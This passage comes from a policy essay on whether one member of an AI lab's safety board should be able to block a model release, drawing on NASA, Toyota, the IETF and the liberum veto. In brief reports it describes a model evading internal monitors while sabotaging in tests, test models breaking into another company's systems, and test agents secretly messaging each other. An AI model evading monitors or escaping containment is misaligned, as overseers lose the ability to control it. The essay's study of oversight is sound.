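A second consent round might have raised two further objections, the first based on OpenAI's own rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, once a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that the company designated Astra as Critical without first making that update,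 and argues that it was improvising safeguards instead of applying a standard it had set beforehand.

OpenAI could reply that it had worked out suitable safeguards but had not yet added them to the framework. It had also slowed training, not only the release. After other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back its large training run until 28 August. But a board with only the published framework could not have checked Astra's safeguards against a written standard. An objection on that ground would have been reasoned, and publishing the standard would have been a simple way to resolve it.

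The second possible objection concerns the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI had added, so a board member could have argued that this part of the amendment was weaker than it looked.

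OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's behaviour drew about half as many flags for serious problems. Six members of a seven-member board might well accept this reasonable answer, but consent decision-making would require satisfying the seventh as well.

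The Hugging Face incident also shows a limit of any rule about releases. Those models did their damage during testing, before the company had proposed to release them, so a safety board with power only over releases would have had no release to object to. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's account that its responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

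OpenAI has since begun to move its checks earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. This documentation would give an objector specific claims to challenge, but she would still need the power to hold up the run while someone answered her.

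OpenAI's statements on GPT-6 Astra don't show whether the delay began with one person's objection, and they name no objector or committee. The Safety Advisory Group may have been unanimous, or its chair may have settled a disagreement. The Safety and Security Committee may have asked for the delay, or the chief executive may have ordered it before either body had to act. For GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved later that month, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to press reports. To compare either case with consent decision-making, outsiders would need to know what the objectors argued, which changes addressed their concerns, and whether they then withdrew their objections.

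## What single-person stops have done in other fields

No ordinary adviser at OpenAI or Anthropic can stop a release, so the labs have no record of how such a power works, but other fields do. Launch teams, car factories, the engineers who write internet standards and the old Polish parliament have all let one person hold up a decision, with results ranging from a few seconds' delay to a government that could not act.

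### One "no-go" before a launch

Before a rocket launch, the person running the countdown asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and each answers "go" or "no-go". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that one "no-go" holds the rocket, and nobody has to win an argument first. Controllers then pause the countdown and work on the problem. If they can't resolve it in time, they move the launch to another day. Many of the reasons for a "no-go" are limits that engineers wrote down long before launch day, such as a maximum wind speed. Managers can waive some of these limits.

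On 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, NASA managers called off its launch because of crosswinds. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they then asked everyone concerned, including contractors, about trying again the next morning, and nobody raised a problem with the solid rocket boosters. About ninety minutes later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, met to discuss a forecast of severe cold.

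The engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said using it to seal a joint was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them. The forecast for the new launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

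In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA manager, said he was appalled but would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objection, so the objection temporarily blocked the launch.

The company's objection lasted less than an hour because the company's managers could withdraw it. They asked for five minutes off the call with NASA and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves to recommend launching. When the call resumed, NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

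Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, its staff were instead trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. NASA had asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern. He had none, partly because he had been trying to get the data since October and still didn't have it. The engineers could say only that they couldn't rule out a failure, and their objection lost because managers demanded evidence that the engineers had already complained was missing.

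The proposed delay also seemed to grow during the argument, from a few hours, which managers might have accepted, to months. In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol had wanted to wait until noon or later on launch day. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, took the 53°F limit as a new rule for all launches that might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. The poll could not protect the crew from this danger because nobody polled reported it.

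### NASA's dissent process

NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, use Challenger and the shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003, as their two examples of dissent that never reached the right decision makers. The agency's later rules are mainly meant to fix that failure. Its governance handbook (NASA, 2020) lets a team member agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The dissenter needs "a clear and sound rationale", and the handbook rules out vague or unyielding opposition.

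The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take them to the next level of management. A dissenter who loses can keep appealing, up to the head of the agency. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), anyone can use the process regardless of seniority, and it forbids retribution.

A dissent doesn't stop the work, though. NASA's interim directive on space flight programmes, which was extended to 31 January 2026 while a new edition awaited approval, lets a manager "proceed at risk" during the appeal, as long as the next level up knows. That is reasonable for a design choice that engineers can change next month, but it would be much less useful before a launch, or before a lab publishes a model's weights, because the appeal might be decided after the damage is done.

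The same directive comes closer to a real stop with its "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whom NASA appoints and pays from outside the programme's budget. They must formally agree to any decision about the remaining safety risk. Where lives are at stake, the people who will take the risk, or their official representatives, must also consent. But if a technical authority refuses, the dispute moves up through the same levels, and the manager may again proceed at risk in the meantime. The directive doesn't explain how that permission fits with the duty to get agreement first.

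The appeals process also now has fewer people at the top. In a 2026 reorganisation, the agency's associate administrator took on the job of chief engineer, ExecutiveGov reports. Under the directive, those are separate levels of engineering authority, so an engineer who appeals past the chief engineer may now be appealing to the same person.

There is little evidence on whether the process works. The training slides mention numerous dissents that improved safety. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's review of dissent channels across US agencies, found few public success stories. Both may be right, since people who fix a fault after an internal complaint have no reason to announce it.

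The 2024 dispute over Boeing's Starliner capsule is the best-documented recent test of NASA's culture, if not of the formal process. Several thrusters failed as the capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and managers disagreed about whether the pair should come home in it. NASA released an investigation in February 2026, based partly on 66 interviews. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, reports that some interviewees felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared opposing the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill". The burden of proof had shifted to the objectors, as it had before the Challenger disaster 38 years earlier, even though NASA now had written protection for dissenters.

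This time the cautious side won, and NASA brought the capsule back empty after 93 days instead of the planned 8 to 14. Another thruster failed on the way down. The capsule landed safely, so a crew would probably have survived, but they would have had no backup for one direction of control.

### Toyota's andon cord

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can call a halt by pulling the andon cord, named after a Japanese paper lantern. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a worker can use it to stop the whole factory without fear of punishment. The part about punishment matters, but a pull very rarely stops the factory, and most pulls don't even stop the line. Jeffrey Liker describes the usual sequence in *The Toyota Way* (2004):

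1. A worker notices a fault, or falls behind, and pulls the cord.
2. A yellow light shows which station needs help, and a tune plays. The line keeps moving.
3. The team leader comes over. On a line that builds a car a minute, the leader has perhaps 15 to 30 seconds before the car reaches the end of the station.
4. If the two of them solve the problem in that time, the leader cancels the call.
5. If they don't, the light turns red and that section of the line stops.
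6. The leader restarts it when the problem is under control, and the team looks for the cause later.

Toyota keeps a few finished cars between sections of the line, so neighbouring sections can keep working for several minutes when one stops. A 30-second stop on a line that makes a car a minute reduces output by half a car at most, and often by nothing, because the spare cars keep the next section supplied.

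Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reports that a worker pulled the andon cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. A worker can pull the cord just to have someone else take a look, without being sure that something is wrong or having to argue that it is.

When a worker on Toyota's assembly line pulls the cord to report a problem, the team leader can cancel the call, so the cord is not a veto. But the leader has to come and look, and if nobody responds, the line stops automatically. At NASA, by contrast, work can continue if a manager does nothing about a dissent.

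Toyota made an exception to stopping the line for defects when stopping became expensive. Mishina's case study describes a run of defective seats at the Georgetown plant. Replacements took so long to arrive that the plant let the cars continue with the wrong seats and fixed them afterwards in a parking area, which gradually filled up. Pulling the cord to stop the line causes little delay when two people can fix the fault in half a minute. A doubt about an AI model that takes three weeks of testing to settle is more like the seat problem.

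Similar rights exist where the stakes are higher. US offshore rigs must give workers the authority to stop unsafe work, and federal rules protect nuclear workers who report safety concerns. A halt on a rig can cost far more than half a car, so managers have more reason to resent it, and a rule against punishment matters more.

### Rough consensus on internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate. It decides by "rough consensus" rather than by voting, because anyone can join its mailing lists. There is no fixed membership to count votes from, and a company could send fifty employees to outvote everyone else. Pete Resnick explains rough consensus in RFC 7282 (2014), a memo in the IETF's document series.

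In Resnick's account, a group reaches rough consensus when "all issues are addressed, but not necessarily accommodated". Anyone may raise a technical objection, and the working group has to deal with it on its merits. The chair then judges whether the group has really considered the point and has a good reason to go ahead. If so, the standard can advance even if the objector still disagrees. The chair doesn't decide by counting people on each side, so a hundred in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if nobody has answered the five.

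A dispute over web encryption shows how this works. By 2016 a working group was well into its work on version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects traffic between browsers and websites. It had removed an old way of exchanging keys because anyone who recorded encrypted traffic and later stole the server's private key could decrypt the recording. In September 2016 a representative of large US financial firms asked the group to keep the old method. The firms relied on it to decrypt traffic inside their own networks to look for fraud and diagnose faults.

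This was a reasoned objection from people whom the result would affect. Other members answered that the old method endangered everyone who used the protocol, and that the firms could keep running the previous version internally. Engineers sympathetic to the firms then drafted a technical alternative. The group debated it in Prague in July 2017 but did not agree to adopt it. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without the old method.

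Under consent, the firms' representative could have held up the standard until he was satisfied. In this case, he was entitled to an answer, and the chairs decided when he had received one. He could also have appealed to the chairs, then to the area director above them, and then to two higher boards.

The arrangement depends heavily on the chair. A careless or biased chair can declare a point answered because he is tired of hearing it, and appeals are slow. These faults do less harm at the IETF than they would on a safety board, because the old version of a protocol still works while engineers argue about a new one. Those who lose can also go elsewhere, which people exposed to a dangerous AI model cannot do. Supporters of monitoring, for example, took their work to a European standards body, which published its own variant of the protocol in 2018.

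### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, normally met every two years for six weeks. Its deputies were nobles, and custom required them to agree. For a long time, the majority negotiated until opponents gave way. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let the session run past its legal limit and left Warsaw. His colleagues concluded that they could not continue without his agreement, and the session ended with nothing passed.

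From then on, a single deputy could end a session, without giving a reason, by declaring that he did not allow it to continue. The Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, so his protest also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed on, including taxes and money for the army. In 1669 a deputy ended a session before its six weeks were up, and in 1688 the Sejm broke up before it had chosen a speaker. Of roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, about a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto.

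No higher body could overrule the deputy. To get around him, the nobles formed confederations, special leagues whose assemblies decided by majority. In effect, they had to leave the ordinary constitution in order to act.

Siciński's contemporaries believed he was acting for a powerful magnate, Janusz Radziwiłł. Foreign governments soon saw the same opportunity, because bribing one deputy was far cheaper than bribing a majority. Suppose each of 170 deputies has an independent 1% chance of being willing to take a bribe. The chance that at least one would take it is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁰, or 82%. On a board of seven it would be about 7%, which is a further reason to keep a consent board small.

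In 1764 Russia and Prussia, which preferred a weak neighbour, agreed to preserve the Polish constitution, including the veto. In 1768 Russia pressed the Sejm to list the veto among the laws it could never change. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of Poland's territory. A reforming Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791, which it could pass by majority because it had met as a confederation. Russia invaded in 1792, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state.

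The veto was one of several causes. Long wars had ruined the country, the king had little power of his own, and a few great families controlled many of the deputies. A parliament that voted by majority might also have been bribed, at a higher price. Still, the veto stopped the Sejm from raising the taxes and troops that might have kept the country's neighbours out.

Rousseau, whom Polish nobles had asked for advice, proposed keeping the veto but confining it to fundamental laws. A deputy who used it alone would later face a special court, which would either condemn him to death or order public honours for him for life. This would have discouraged bribery, but it would also have deterred honest deputies who were only 90% sure of their objections.

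### Comparing the stops

| Stop | How long it lasts | Reasons needed | Cost of a false alarm | Protection of the objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "no-go" | Minutes to days | A fault or a breached limit | A later launch | Reporting problems is part of the job |
| NASA's Formal Dissent | No automatic stop | A sound written case | Mostly staff time | The rules forbid retribution |
| Andon cord | Usually seconds | None when pulling | Usually less than one car | Nobody may punish a pull |
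| Rough consensus | Until the chair finds the point answered | A technical argument | Weeks or months of debate | Open discussion and appeals |
| Liberum veto | Until the next session, often two years | None | A whole session's laws | Deputies' immunity, and often a powerful patron |

Toyota's workers don't have to justify pulling the cord, and Polish deputies didn't have to justify a veto, so a demand for reasons does not by itself distinguish the useful stops from the ruinous one. Toyota can do without reasons because the team leader will find out within a minute whether there was a problem. The longer a stop lasts, the more the others need to know what would end it. A block on an AI release could last weeks, as the delay to GPT-6 Astra did, so an objector should have to explain her objection.

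Protecting the objector doesn't explain the difference either. Polish deputies, including those who were bribed, were among the best protected objectors in the table. Boisjoly and Thompson, who were right, had no comparable protection. Protection makes people more willing to object, which helps only if the organisation can cope with frequent stops.

The veto did differ from the other stops in two ways. First, a "no-go" holds one launch and the cord stops one section of a line, but the veto voided every law of the session, including those unrelated to the complaint. A safety board could avoid this mistake by letting an objection block only the release it concerns, or only the risky part of it, while the lab's other work continues. Second, nobody could end the veto by dealing with its cause. A mechanic can fix the fault behind a "no-go", a team leader can clear the call, and an IETF chair can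 rule that the group has answered the point, but once a Polish deputy had gone home, his colleagues had nothing to fix and nobody to appeal to.

Challenger is a warning against the opposite mistake, making an objection too easy to override. The people who overrode it had a customer to please, so a judge who can lift a block raised on a safety board has to be independent of the managers who want to launch. Toyota's team leaders also answer for output, but if they wrongly clear a call, inspectors can usually still catch the defective car.

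Four cases can't establish a general rule. They are famous partly because of how they ended, and a parliament whose veto caused little trouble would be less likely to appear in such a list. A larger collection would not solve this selection problem if its compiler chose cases in the same way. The cases also combine several features, which makes their effects hard to separate. The liberum veto, for example, was long, unexplained, sweeping and impossible to appeal, so its history can't show which of these did the most harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues gathered fifty older mechanisms for refusing or checking a decision, which they describe as illustrations, not as evidence that such arrangements would transfer to AI.

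Counting stops would not settle it either because, as they also note, frequent stops may mean that people are alert or that the work upstream is poor. A proper test would compare similar organisations with and without a single-person stop, and count both the disasters avoided and the good decisions delayed. The four cases can still refute overly broad claims. Toyota's line shows that an organisation can let any one person call a halt, many times a day, and keep working. Poland's parliament shows that such a power can do harm even when most of the people who hold it mean well.

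## Whether board members know enough and are free to object

Premise 3 is that the members of a safety board know enough, and are free enough, to object when they should. A worker on Toyota's line meets both conditions, because she can see the fault in front of her and nobody may punish her for pulling the cord.

### Who is missing from the board

In a sociocratic school, pupils can help make the rules they have to live with. A lab's safety board consists of employees or directors, so users and the public have no say. For example, an attacker could use the model to shut down the computers of a hospital that had no chance to object to its release.

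NASA asks astronauts or their representatives to accept the risk of a flight, but a lab can't ask everyone whom a model might affect, and some of them would always refuse. The lab could give a board seat or two to outsiders, such as someone who runs computer security for hospitals. That member would probably ask questions the engineers hadn't thought of. But she could turn a worry into a reasoned objection only if the lab showed her the evidence and had someone explain it to her.

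The consent rule also treats people outside the board unequally. One member with a reasoned objection can block a release on behalf of those it might harm, but a member speaking for those it would help, such as security teams waiting for a better tool, can only argue against the objection. This is reasonable if releasing a dangerous model is far worse than holding back a safe one. Still, a board with nobody who understands how delay can harm people may not look very hard for an amendment that would let the release go ahead.

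### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's executives appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may reappoint them. OpenAI says this keeps some experience in the group while bringing in fresh perspectives. But a member who delays a launch may need the same executives to reappoint her within the year, which could discourage her from objecting. A single three-year term without reappointment would also bring in new people and would remove that pressure, though the executives would still control the rest of her career at OpenAI.

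Members may also have money at stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, 47% of the company belonged to current and former employees and to investors other than Microsoft and the nonprofit after its 2025 reorganisation. If a member owns shares worth $5 million and expects a blocked launch to lower their price by 2%, she expects to lose $100,000 on paper by objecting, while most of the harm she hopes to prevent would fall on strangers and might never happen. The framework's rules on membership don't mention shares.

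### OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the group of directors that can halt a release, has become more independent of management since it began. Its first members, named in May 2024, included chief executive Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He had left the committee by September, and the new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2024). The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

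In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government on AI standards. The Foundation confirms that Kolter still chairs the committee, but its announcement doesn't list the other members. If the other three have stayed, the committee has five members.

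Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this overlap keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". A director who knows the company's plans can also question a launch early. But she may approve a budget that assumes an October launch and later have to judge whether that launch is safe. She has a legal duty to ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but her earlier approval of the plan may still influence her judgment.

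Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings only as non-voting observers. Christiano's appointment therefore appears to fulfil a commitment to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In his government job, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

Not For Private Gain points to other ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature it on its website. The nonprofit also has a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $200 billion. If a blocked release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it said in March it would spend in the next year. That loss could matter even to a director who cares only about the charity's good works.

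The committee's members are all part-time, and the same report found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Suppose a member can spare four days a month, and the company brings the committee two models that month. She has two days for each if she does nothing else. An assistant could read test transcripts for her. Without one, she has to rely largely on what the company's managers choose to summarise.

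### Does a veto change who gets the job?

One way to strengthen the advisers would be to give the chair of the Safety Advisory Group a veto over releases, perhaps shared with the head of the Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks. (The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026; OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

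One objection to this proposal is that a veto changes who gets the job. Executives may appoint a sharp critic who can only advise them, but prefer someone more accommodating if the post includes the power to stop a launch. The comparison is then between a good adviser who has to persuade people and a weaker one who can block a launch.

Suppose the good adviser notices 70% of dangerous models and persuades the chief executive to stop 60% of those, so she prevents 42% of dangerous releases. A weaker chair who vetoes every danger he sees does better if he notices more than 42%. If the adviser were persuasive 90% of the time, the chair would have to notice more than 63%, so even a small drop in quality could cancel the benefit of the veto. The reply is therefore stronger the more a lab's chief executive already listens to good advice.

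The reply is weaker for a board of seven. In the worked example of error rates, each member notices half of the dangerous AI models, and a majority vote stops half of them. Suppose the consent rule leads executives to choose members who notice only 30%. If the members judge independently, at least one of them still objects to about 92% of the dangerous models (1 − 0.7⁷).

This result depends on the members having different weaknesses. If the executives appoint seven people who all trust the same monitoring software, the seven may miss the same dangers, and in the extreme case they would together stop only the 30% that one member would stop alone. Consent also gives the executives more reason to appoint like-minded members, because a single sceptic could stop every launch, whereas under majority voting the others could outvote her.

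In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over the next three years, that a rapid acceleration in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He adds that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make this risk acceptable. The nonprofit still put him on a committee with the power to halt releases, so worried people are not always kept out of such roles.

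But OpenAI hasn't published the committee's voting rule, so he may not be able to halt a release alone. Directors who welcome a critic as one voice in five might hesitate to let him block a release by himself. The nonprofit also needed another director who would stay off the company's board, and that need favoured an outsider. One appointment can't show what would happen if every member could stop a launch.

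A lab could weaken the selection effect by letting someone other than its executives choose the board members. Anthropic does something similar for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each reviewer, and reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on it and similar companies.

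If every member of a safety board had to meet those conditions, most of the people who know the model best would be excluded, since they work at the lab and many own shares in it. A board with both lab employees and independent members would keep some of that knowledge. If any one member can block a release, even two independent members on a board of seven could affect whether a model is released.

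### What a member has to see

The seventh member's better objections all depend on details, such as how far the model got in a simulated attack and how long testers had access to it. She would learn none of these details from a report that read "below the threshold in all categories".

Members of OpenAI's advisory group review the test reports and other relevant materials. Other employees may ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI limits access to highly sensitive information. An engineer who reads only the summary may not be able to find a mistake in a test he helped build.

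Anthropic shares more. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. But these staff receive the final version, so anyone who didn't comment on the draft may discover a problem only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided.

Even complete results from the finished model can miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A board member therefore needs incident records and a description of what the monitors don't cover.

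It is unclear whether OpenAI's directors had such records before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In May, a team at OpenAI had noticed that test agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain says the public doesn't know whether anybody told the committee about this or other failures to contain the models.

The committee can require reports from management, but it has to know that there is something to ask about. Kolter also has access to the information that the company's board receives on safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025), but that doesn't help if the board hasn't been told either. A lab could require staff to report certain events to the committee within a day or two, such as any case in which a model gets out of its test environment, whether or not managers consider them serious.

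### Whom a member may ask

A member who finds something odd in a transcript may need to show it to someone who has seen the same thing in another company's model. OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group consult independent experts, but doesn't let individual members do so. If the other six see no need for a second opinion, the seventh may have to object without one. Letting any member consult an expert the lab has already cleared might persuade her that her objection is mistaken, and it would be a much smaller step than giving her a veto.

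Since November 2026 there have been more outsiders to ask. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so people outside the company should at least be able to learn what its assessors couldn't examine.

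Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. For a board member, it would also matter whether she could ask an assessor a question without permission from the managers who want to launch.

### Whether the reasons can be published

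A consent meeting can work in private because only the other members have to understand an objection. Publication lets outsiders check the board's judgement and gives an overruled member some evidence that her objection had merit.

Anthropic lists four main grounds for removing material from a public Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. An outside reviewer gets a nearly complete version, from which the company removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified and whether the missing material affects any disagreement with the report.

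The company has to commission such a review only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree set out in the policy, and the redactions hide information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. If a model had alarming cyber skills but couldn't automate research to that degree, the company could heavily redact its report without having to commission a review, although the Trust can request one.

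OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying a major model. It may shorten or redact these to protect intellectual property or safety. An objector whose argument rested on a redacted result would have trouble defending that argument in public under either policy.

### Where an overruled member can go

Both companies let staff report breaches of their safety policies. At Anthropic, staff can report anonymously and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a director. The company promises to protect people who report, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

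These channels suit someone who has found a broken rule. The seventh member may accept that everybody followed the procedure and still think they reached the wrong answer, in which case an investigator checking for breaches would find none. OpenAI employees can also raise concerns about how the company implements its framework, but its rules include no provision for a member of the advisory group to take a disagreement to the directors and get a ruling.

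OpenAI's board can reverse a management decision, so it already has the power to hear an appeal, but an overruled adviser has no right to start one. A lab could give her that right without letting her block the release, as long as the directors received her argument in her own words before the launch.

### The labs' case for secrecy

The labs have good reasons not to publish everything. A transcript of a model breaking into a bank's network may convince a board that the model is dangerous, but an attacker could also learn from it how to break in. The same is true of biological tests and of prompts that got past a model's safeguards. Details of training methods are valuable to competitors, and publishing them could increase the danger the board is trying to limit by helping rivals copy a more capable model faster.

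Wider access also makes leaks more likely. If each person who sees a sensitive file has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 0.7% with seven readers and 18% with 200. A lab can reasonably object to showing raw attack transcripts to its whole staff.

A lab has much less reason to withhold dangerous test details from seven board members. They add little to the number of people who already run the tests, and the lab can show them the most sensitive files in a secure room. Anthropic is willing to give full reports to 200 employees, which suggests that sharing them with a small board would be manageable. Consultation is harder, because an expert who can help the seventh member usually needs to see the same dangerous details. Clearing a few experts in advance would limit that risk. If members have to guess what they may share, both they and the lab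 are at risk.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Some material had reportedly gone to an outside safety organisation.

A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. In the statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

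The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in for an investigation, and it was Korbak's job to talk to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the company was working out its policies for that investigation as it went along.

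Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked IT to remove that access, later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press.

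Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the researchers are defending themselves. The two accounts conflict even on whether the rules were clear. Neither account describes the three as members of the Safety Advisory Group or as trying to block a release. A few days earlier, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, so staff objections could evidently still affect a decision about a model.

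The dismissals bear more directly on consulting outsiders. If OpenAI's account is right, a board member can protect herself by following the rules, provided she can find out what they are, but if the researchers are right, even checking with her managers might not be enough. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. They offer no survey or testimony, and they have an interest in making the claim, but the worry is plausible. An employee who doesn't know why three colleagues lost their jobs can't tell which of her own conversations are safe. The researchers ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is true.

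### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some lab employees since January 2026. It covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most employees on a safety board. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk.

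SB 53 protects employees who report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or correct it. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. It also doesn't protect directors who aren't employees, so members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can't rely on it.

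The legal test is also harder to meet than the test for a reasoned objection. "We cannot rule it out" can be a good reason to run more tests, but it may not give a member reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. She might then be allowed to block a release under the board's rules but have no protection under SB 53 if the company punished her for doing so.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including shareholders and non-executive directors. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A person with reasonable grounds to believe a report is true can make it inside the company or to a public authority. She may go to the public in narrower circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. If her employer then penalises her, it has to prove that it had another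 justification.

But the report has to concern a breach of law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a report about the release of a badly tested model might qualify, but a report about a lawful decision that one member considers reckless would not. It is less clear how far the directive would help someone who works only in California.

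### What silence costs

The table uses the worked model to show how much it matters if some members see a danger and say nothing. In the first row, each of the seven members notices half of the dangerous AI models and always speaks up. In the second, each member independently keeps quiet about half of the dangerous models she notices. In the third, members speak up as in the first row, except that fear silences all seven one time in five. No row includes a validity test.

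| How members behave | Stopped if one objection is enough | Stopped by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks up | 99.2% | 50% |
| Each keeps quiet half the time | 86.7% | 7.1% |
| All seven keep quiet together one time in five | 79.4% | 40% |

If board members are often reluctant to object, that is in one way an argument for consent over majority voting. Under consent, only one member has to find the courage to object, while blocking a release by majority vote takes four.

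Shared fear does more damage under consent, even though members speak up far more often in the third row than in the second. A dismissal that nobody can explain could create such fear, since every member hears about it at the same time. A lab that adopted consent could reduce the danger by writing down what members may discuss and with whom, and by requiring independent directors to approve any member's dismissal.

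## What blocking one release changes when rivals continue

Suppose the seventh member raises an objection that nobody can answer, so the board blocks the release. Premise 4 is that blocking the release lowers the danger.

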